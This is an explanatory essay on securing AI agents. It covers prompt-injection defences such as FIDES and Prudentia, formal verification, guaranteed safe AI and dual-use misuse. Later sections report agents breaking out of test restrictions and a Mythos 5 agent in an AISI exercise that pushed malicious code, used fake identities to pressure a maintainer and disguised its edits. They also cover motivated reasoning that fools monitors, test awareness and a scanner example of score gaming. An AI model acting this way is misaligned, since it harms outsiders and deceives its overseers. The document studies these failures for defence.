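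In Ana's case, the agent could look at the press release and leave the other documents hidden, so the email to Chen would go through. That wouldn't work if Ana wanted the agent to compare all three documents and tell Chen whatever he was allowed to know.

FIDES also deliberately allows one kind of leak. Suppose an agent reads a secret salary and emails one of two people depending on whether the salary is above a certain amount. The email doesn't contain the secret, but anyone who can see who received it learns something about the salary. Costa and colleagues decided that preventing this would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read a secret could then do almost nothing that outsiders might observe.

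Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected an output and drop the other labels. *Sightline* (2026) tested this with an agent based on a small model, Qwen3-8B. The method removed 50% of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes, and kept the labels on almost all the attacks. These results are useful, but the method brings back a component that is right only most of the time, and an attacker can look for the cases it gets wrong.

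Developers could also divide the work among several agents so that only some of them see secrets. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this would help by simulating thousands of tasks. The simulation used no language models and only tracked how labels spread between agents. Fewer actions received the sensitive label when there were more agents, when agents could communicate directly, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools.

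More agents also mean more connections to watch. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Even with an ideal layout, some labels spread too far. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a safe way to remove labels. For example, Ana could approve the email to Chen, but only after checking that it contained nothing from the salary list.

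### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, to measure how much these restrictions reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when it was not under attack. The simple agent cannot hide data from the model.

| Setting | Simple agent, no rules | Simple agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
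| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unrestricted agent.

In return, the number of successful injections fell from 152 to zero. This count excludes a few cases that the benchmark considered successes but Costa and colleagues did not, such as attacks that the rules had already blocked. The simple agent also had no successful injections once it had to follow the rules, while FIDES without the rules let 21 attacks through. So the rules provide the security, and hiding data restores some of the usefulness.

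Some of the lost tasks conflict directly with the rules. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The file might contain an attack, so the monitor blocks payments once the agent has read it, and a more capable model wouldn't change that. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mishandled the stored names, and better models help with those. With FIDES, OpenAI's o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

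Hiding data from an agent can also lead to bad decisions. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which came from outsiders. It decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without finding out what it was for. The benchmark counted this as a success.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that FIDES should not be compared with an unrestricted agent, because in practice products such as GitHub Copilot protect users by asking them to approve each important action. They argue that a fairer measure is how many tasks an agent can finish without interrupting anyone. On AgentDojo with GPT-5, a basic agent that asks before every important action finished 35.1% of tasks without asking. FIDES finished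 57.1%, and Prudentia, a new design built on FIDES, finished 72.7%. When a person approved everything it asked for, the basic agent finished 72.3%, about the same as Prudentia finished without help.

Prudentia gains partly by telling the planning model the rules, so that the model can look for a plan that obeys them. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. Users should answer more carefully when they get fewer requests, because people who see constant warnings start to approve them without reading. But if the user approves the email without noticing an eleventh item that an attacker has hidden in it, that item also gets the user's authority.

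In a second test, with tasks much like the GitLab example, the agent had to post a comment or upvote a post on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites that contained attacks. Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. It also usually completed more tasks than the basic agent, which the attackers' instructions sometimes confused. The design works well here because an agent can post a given comment without reading what anyone else has written.

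Because of the extra planning, the average banking task using GPT-4o cost 3.9 cents with Prudentia, compared with 0.4 cents for a simple agent under the same rules. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't yet tried to reduce this cost, and the price of running models is falling quickly. A more lasting limitation is that the guarantee assumes the tools and their descriptions can be trusted. The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that misunderstands its user and does something harmful that the rules allow.

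### Will more capable agents break out?

A common objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a flaw in any restrictions placed on it. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got past their restrictions and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the principles of complete mediation, least privilege and information-flow control did not fail, because the restrictions had not applied them across the whole boundary.

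That seems right about the incident, but it answers the objection only weakly. Almost any escape looks like an implementation failure afterwards. The break-ins that Anderson's panel studied in 1972 were also implementation failures, and they kept happening for years. The important question is whether engineers can build a boundary with no flaw that a highly capable agent can find. The paper accepts that this is difficult, particularly when the boundary depends on large, general-purpose services. Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small enough to analyse completely therefore becomes more important as agents improve.

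More capable models also help defenders. The models that found hundreds of bugs in Firefox could search a monitor's code before anyone relies on it, and a small monitor has far less code that could contain bugs than a browser does. Greater capability also doesn't help an agent get past a restriction that has no flaws. For example, an agent can't spend money from an account it has no way to access, although it might persuade a person to spend the money for it.

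Explicit rules have further advantages over training. An engineer can read a rule and see why the monitor refused a request. If the monitor works correctly, tightening a policy never permits anything the old policy blocked, whereas retraining a model to fix one weakness can introduce another. Engineers can also check a monitor against an exact specification, as the next section discusses.

Even so, the pressure to loosen the rules is strong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a year earlier, the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. That access is now routine, and the company's developers are more productive as a result. Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing as agents get more access. Least privilege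 can't reverse this growth, because it allows an agent whatever access its task requires, and an agent that repairs a service may need permission to shut it down.

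## Mathematical proof that a system is safe

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or model meets a specification on every input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried.

An earlier section described a program that sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a visitor's name. Suppose the program copies the name one byte at a time into places numbered 0 to 63, and a counter *i* holds the number of the next free place. If *i* is 64, the program stops. Otherwise it copies one byte and adds 1 to *i*. To prove that the program never writes outside the 64 places, an engineer looks for a fact that holds before every step, which here is that *i* is between 0 and 64. This holds at the start, when *i* is 0. If it holds before some step, then either *i* is 64 and the program stops, or *i* is at most 63, so the program writes inside the space and *i* rises to at most 64. The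 fact therefore holds before the next step too, so the program never writes outside the space, however long the name is.

A proof about a real program has many thousands of steps like these. Engineers write them in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks each one.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years, including time spent building tools. Later proofs cover the compiled machine code on some processors. Others show that a program running on seL4 can't change another program's data, obtain its secrets or block its access to resources without authorization.

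The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. The developers did find small defects in unverified parts of the kernel, such as its startup code. Those parts deal more directly with the hardware and may be harder to get right, so the comparison isn't perfect. But other verified software has a similar record. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, and its verified core had none of the errors they found in every other compiler.

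seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the guarantee to hold. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. The hardware must work as the formal model describes, and no attached device may overwrite the kernel's memory. The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something about another from how long its own operations take. The developers advise anyone who doubts the result to worry about these assumptions rather than the logic.

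The hardware assumption has failed on real machines, and a proof about code gives no protection against such failures. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could change data it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading nearby rows of a memory chip, which made bits flip.

Verification still suits the software that restricts an AI agent. The rule "No email leaves unless its recipient is on the approved list" is an exact specification, and a proof that the software enforces it would cover every request any model could make, however capable. To get around the rule, an agent would have to look for a flaw in the proof's assumptions. The proof would not show that the list matches what the user wanted, which is the translation problem that the previous section left open.

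### Proofs written by AI

Verifying a small kernel took twenty person-years, which made verification impractical for most software. AI is now removing much of that labor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, while Keles (2026) puts them at a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

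Nobody could read either amount, but a small, trusted checker can accept or reject proofs from an untrusted model, because checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard. seL4's proof assistant follows the same principle and keeps the code that people must trust to a minimum. Proof checking is one of the few ways to get reliable results from an unreliable AI system.

Models can also handle proofs that people expected to take years. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and a person gave the agents only occasional high-level instructions. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that a language model combined with conventional proof tools proved up to 77.6% of the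 theorems in a benchmark from the seL4 proofs.

Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Software specifications are longer and easier to get wrong. Suppose a developer asks a model for a verified program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and the proof checker won't detect that this requirement is missing.

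Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which Claude formalized some of Anthropic's code and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. As proofs get easier to produce, they argue, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the system. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the sorting example suggests they are right.

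### Calculating what a network can do

A trained network is also a program, so engineers can try to prove things about it. A tiny network might have two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which can each take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. Its two hidden units compute max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), and its output is the first unit's value minus the second's. The specification requires the output to be at least 0.5.

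Nobody can test all the possible inputs, but an engineer can push the whole range through the network at once:

1. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the first unit does too.
2. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The second unit replaces negative numbers with 0, so it lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The output is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and at most 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

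This proves that the network meets the specification. The interval [0.6, 1.2] is a *sound* bound, meaning that no permitted input can produce an output outside it. It is also loose, because the true range is [0.8, 1.2]. An output of 0.6 would need *x*₁ to be 0.4 in the first unit and 0.6 in the second, which is impossible because both units receive the same *x*₁, but the method doesn't account for this. If the specification had required an output of at least 0.7, the network would have met it, but this calculation couldn't have proved it.

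Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the output is (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂. Otherwise the second unit is 0 and the output is *x*₁ + *x*₂. Both lie between 0.8 and 1.2. But each hidden unit that could be zero or positive can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying networks of this type is NP-complete, so there is very unlikely to be a method that is fast for every network. They still verified useful properties of networks with 300 hidden units, designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One property was that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed.

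Newer verifiers use tighter bounds and split only where necessary. In VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for these tools, they handle image classifiers with millions of weights. The 2022 competition included a network with 138 million weights, but considered only very small changes to the image. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an anonymous overview, gives a rough limit of a million neurons in specialised cases. Leading language models are far larger, and their attention layers multiply uncertain quantities, which makes the bounds even looser.

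### Guarantees from random noise

For image classifiers, there is a way around the size limit. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed how to get a guarantee without analysing the weights, using a method called *randomised smoothing*. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel value, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the answer stays the same for every picture within this distance of the original:

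*R* = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here *p*A is the probability of the most common label and *p*B is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

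The formula gives the distance at which the top two labels tie. An attacker who moves the picture by a distance *r* moves the cloud of noisy copies by *r*/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the top label's position from 1.28 to 1.28 − *r*/σ and raises the runner-up's from −1.28 by the same amount. When *r* is 0.64, both positions are 0 and each label has a probability of 50%, so the top label remains more likely at any shorter distance.

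A radius of 0.64 is small. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an attacker who changed them all equally could move each by only about 3 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 while staying within the radius. The adversarial training described earlier aimed to resist changes of 8 on the same scale, but it came with no proof.

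Since *p*A is estimated from a sample, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose the software classifies 100,000 noisy copies of the picture, all of them get the same label, and the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of error. Then *p*A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Doubling that radius with the same noise would take around 500 trillion copies. Adding more noise extends the radius with far less computation, but eventually the classifier can't classify the picture correctly.

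Smoothing and interval bounds prove only that small changes to the input won't change the label. The label can still be wrong, so a classifier that mistakes a lorry for the sky can have a valid certificate. The idea of a nearby input doesn't work for a chatbot, because adding one "not" can reverse what a sentence means.

### Rice's theorem

Some writers argue that a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 rules out proofs of AI safety. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

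No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever output a secret file. If one could, then for any program P we could build a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then outputs the file. The new program outputs the file exactly when P finishes, so the checker could decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

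The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as the one for seL4. A fixed network with bounded inputs is even easier in principle, because it always finishes after a known number of steps. A computer also stores each input with limited precision, so the number of possible inputs is finite and a checker could in principle try them all. For a small picture that might take 10³⁷⁸⁰ runs, which is far too many in practice. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation, which the bounds and case-splitting described above are meant to reduce.

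The theorem does apply to a filter that must correctly judge every program an agent might write, but such a filter can still refuse any program it can't verify.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider gives incomputability as one of several reasons why complete control of AI is unattainable. Her definition of complete control includes the ability to predict everything the system does. By that definition, nobody completely controls a phone app either, yet the phone's kernel still stops the app from accessing the banking app's files.

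### "Causes no serious harm"

Specifying what to prove about an AI system is a more basic difficulty than the computation a proof requires. The aircraft network had a specification because engineers could describe "straight ahead and approaching" in numbers, but nobody has written one for "causes no serious harm".

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) explain why it is hard to prove that a chatbot will never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who receives it and what they do next. A developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract its beliefs from its weights. People also disagree about whether certain outcomes count as harm. Developers can use an easier measure as a proxy for harm, but it may stop tracking harm once a system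 optimises for it, as the next section discusses.

Even an exact definition wouldn't be enough, because harm happens in the world and a proof about a network covers only its outputs. To prove that a robot arm never hits anyone, an engineer needs equations for the arm, its motors and the people around it. The proof then covers only what those equations describe, so if the real floor is more slippery than the modeled one, the arm may still hit someone even though the proof is valid.

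### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to deal with these difficulties openly, through "guaranteed safe" systems with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

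For a self-driving car, the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. The world model would cover the car, the road, the weather and the range of things other people might do. Software in the car would also check for conditions the world model doesn't cover and, if it found any, switch to a simpler backup system with its own, smaller set of guarantees. The verifier can check each planned action without analyzing the network that drives the car. Like a reference monitor, it checks whether the action is permitted, but it also checks the action's consequences.

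The paper argues that this much work is justified because testing can miss rare failures and can't predict what an attacker will do. It compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will contain errors and say that the guarantee should account for them. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Calculating it requires knowing ε, and measuring ε requires the testing that the proof was meant to replace.

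### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and never to the physical world. NASA's engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They showed that certain faults in the code wouldn't occur, but they couldn't show that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes around 20% of the risk to software.

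He also thinks the most serious threats are too complicated to model. He argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need measurements to start the simulation from, and Google's map of just one-millionth of a human brain took years and filled 1.4 petabytes.

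Martinez Suñe replied that Dickson had overstated the proposal, which allows a specification to limit the probability of harm and doesn't require a failure rate of zero. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, gave a fuller answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model needs to be sound but doesn't need to be precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is useful if the prediction is true. The interval [0.6, 1.2] was likewise safe to rely on although it was too wide.

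The comparison also shows a weakness in the reply. The interval is sound because it follows from the network's weights, which the engineer has in full. No one has a complete description of the world, so the claim that a model's range contains the true value depends on scientific evidence, which is strong when the model predicts a machine's temperature but weak when it predicts how a crowd will behave.

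Ammann applies her argument to viruses. She writes that scientists could show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, which doesn't require simulating a body. Because the bound is loose, the test would reject some useful gene therapies. It would also pass a virus that destroys wheat. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, discusses the biology such proposals need and compares it to a thousand years of progress.

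Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, defends a simpler scheme in a comment on Ammann's post. A safety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine would provably make nothing else, much like the bank's chatbot with its 100 approved questions. This avoids modelling the body, and engineers could specify it today. But the board, rather than the proof, would have to judge which sequences are harmful, and laboratories would have to wait for approval to make new ones.

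Dickson's last objection is that a customer can't tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof covers. Ammann suggests linking the machine to the proof with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware. This would require better hardware than today's, since Chuang and colleagues forged this kind of evidence with equipment costing under $1,000.

Ammann herself thinks the proposal suits electricity grids and supply chains but isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify. Omohundro accepts that bounding methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers, so he would put the proof in a gatekeeper between the model and the world. In another comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters describe the approach as suited to closed, well-understood areas when they argue that it is feasible, but as necessary for advanced AI in general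 when they argue that it is important. He concedes that these are often different people. The complaint still seems fair, because most of what people now use AI for involves language, which the approach leaves out.

### What the programme had delivered by 2026

Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The largest attempt to provide one is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2024. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper.

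In 2025 the programme cancelled the £18 million part that would have trained AI models for this purpose. Its leadership said in an interview that they now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). Ammann has taken over as director and is moving the money to tools that help AI agents write and check formal models (Ammann, 2026, *Safeguarded AI*). She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims to make society more resilient instead.

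The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where verification has its best record. In an American military programme, components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even aboard a piloted helicopter. As of May 2026, Ammann's plan described goals but named no finished application, and ARIA still had application funding to allocate. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, so it is too early to call it a failure, but nobody has yet used it to guarantee how a general-purpose AI system will affect the physical world.

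The biggest advances of 2026 came in writing proofs, and AI companies made many of them outside the programme. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but doubted it would soon help with world models and specifications. Ammann expected it to help with all three, and her plan now includes tools for people deciding whether a specification is the right one. She notes that as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

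## Harm without a security breach

Suppose a customer with a valid account asks a model for a program that tests whether a known bug in a web server can still be exploited. A security team would run the program on its own server to check whether a patch worked, while a criminal would run it on somebody else's. Both can word the request identically, so the model can't tell them apart. Nobody has stolen a password or tricked the model, and every access check has passed.

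Security specialists call such knowledge *dual-use*. Anthropic deals with the problem partly by choosing its customers. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the company offers Mythos 5 without safety classifiers through an invitation-only programme for defensive work. Its generally available sibling model, Fable 5, has the classifiers. The company can find out who its customers are, which a model can't reliably infer from a prompt. The arrangement doesn't help a small business that wants to test its own patch but has no invitation.

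### Harmless pieces of a harmful project

A user can also split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. Suppose a project has five parts, a service has ten million customers, and 1% of them ask about any given part for ordinary reasons. An attacker who asks about one part is then hidden among 100,000 innocent people. If the five interests were unrelated, the expected number of innocent customers asking about all five would be 10,000,000 × 0.01⁵, or 0.001, so a company that compared the requests in each account would have strong evidence against anyone who asked about all five. The evidence is weaker when interests are related, and a chemistry student may well ask about all five. An attacker can also spread the parts across five accounts, with one company or several, so that no account contains more than one part.

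Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt tested a version of this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that would attempt them but lacked the skill to complete them. The strong model did the difficult, harmless parts of each task, and the weak one did the rest. When the task was to write code with a security flaw, the pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model succeeded more than 3% of the time alone. The strong model's developer could have read all of its answers without finding anything harmful.

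### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a model is not safe or unsafe in itself. Companies test models for harmful outputs before release, and some campaigners want to restrict open models, because they assume otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to make a model safe to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

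Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example. The text of a phishing email may be an ordinary request to look at an invoice. The malicious part is the attachment or the linked page, which the model that wrote the email never received. A model that refused to write persuasive business emails would be useless to honest businesses, and criminals would write the emails themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences that can examine the harmful part, such as email scanners and browser warnings.

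This fits Khlaaf's proposal to assess each use of a model separately. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. It calls most safety work on large language models "upstream" because that work considers dangers that aren't tied to one use, such as a model evading human control.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but not their general rule. Some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, and developers have to decide case by case.

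The case for safeguards in a model depends on what users could do without the model. Hardly anyone needs its help to write a phishing email, so a safeguard would do little to reduce phishing. But few people have an honest reason to ask for detailed help with a biological weapon, and someone the model refuses may be unable to get that help elsewhere. Suppose that without safeguards someone would cause a biological catastrophe once in ten years on average, and that a safeguard makes nine in ten would-be attackers give up. The average time between catastrophes would then be a hundred years, even though one attacker in ten still gets through.

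*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the company's strong biological safeguards. He cites worrying results from uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and says Anthropic has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

Even these safeguards are imperfect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, mentions that Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier. In October, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it. So Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about most everyday misuse, and their critic is right that a few dangers justify safeguards in the model, even imperfect ones.

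### A score that rises while security falls

An agent can also do harm when no user wants any, because its developer rewarded the wrong thing. Suppose a company's security scanner lists 100 warnings, each for one real flaw in its software. Staff repair up to 30 flaws a week, working only from the list. The company then adds an agent for ten hours a week and scores it by the number of warnings it clears. In one hour, the agent can clear one warning by repairing the flaw, or ten by marking them as false alarms without repairing anything.

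| How the agent spends its ten hours | Warnings cleared (the score) | Flaws repaired by agent and staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No agent | 0 | 30 |
| Ten on repairs | 10 | 40 |
| Five on repairs, five on false alarms | 55 | 35 |
| One on repairs, nine on false alarms | 91 | 10 |
| Ten on false alarms | 100 | 0 |

Up to a point, repairs increase as the score rises. Beyond that point, the score keeps rising while repairs fall, and the best possible score leaves the company worse off than it was without the agent. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described a similar effect in British monetary policy in 1975.

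An agent that never thought of marking false alarms would have stayed in the second row, so the score could have seemed like a good measure in early tests. More computing power or a more capable model makes the last row more likely, because it helps the agent find whatever earns the highest score.

The usual security tools do little here. Encryption can stop outsiders from altering the scanner's settings, but the agent is an authorised insider. There is no bug to patch, since the scanner and the training program both work as their programmers intended. Withdrawing the agent's permission to mark false alarms would help, but real scanners produce many false alarms and somebody has to clear them. Without that permission, the agent might instead rewrite flawed code until the scanner no longer recognised the flaw. Rewarding the agent for security itself would be better, but that requires an exact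 specification of security, which nobody has.

### AISI's test in July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that shows how far an agent may go to finish a task. Agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure everything the models could do.

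In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

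For the maintainer this was an attempted attack, and ordinary code review stopped it. On AISI's side, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and used internet access that the institute had deliberately provided, so nobody had broken through a control. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to, and AISI concludes that it used deception to complete its task. In some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible by the intended route, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

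AISI is now tightening its network controls and adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Limiting the agent's access would have prevented much of this, as it would in other products. But an agent that contributes to public software projects needs some of the same access that the Mythos 5 agent abused.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Claude probably had no chance to reach an outside system in most of those transcripts, so four in 481 million isn't a useful failure rate.

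### Did the model know?

AISI (2026) uses *alignment* to mean whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people have given it. During the July attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had simply been mistaken about them, better information should have stopped it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it whether attacking would do harm.

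After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every observed run, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section that said not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A direct order therefore worked much better than information, but it helps only if the operator thinks of it beforehand.

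The model's stated reasons were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and called this "motivated reasoning". It makes monitoring harder because someone who reads the agent's reasoning finds an explanation of why the target isn't real. For that reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company.

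The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated exercises to find out whether the July attack was a fluke. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for runs in which it did not, the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
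| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is only weak reassurance, because the model might have attacked if it had been better at attacking. Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning included a statement that its tools were returning made-up results. It might act differently if it treated the results as real.

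Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. They suspect the original behaviour came from training that favours completing tasks, as in the scanner example, but they had little information about the training and call their evidence relatively indirect.

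### Low risk, weak evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the chance that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe as "low", up from "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that judgement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

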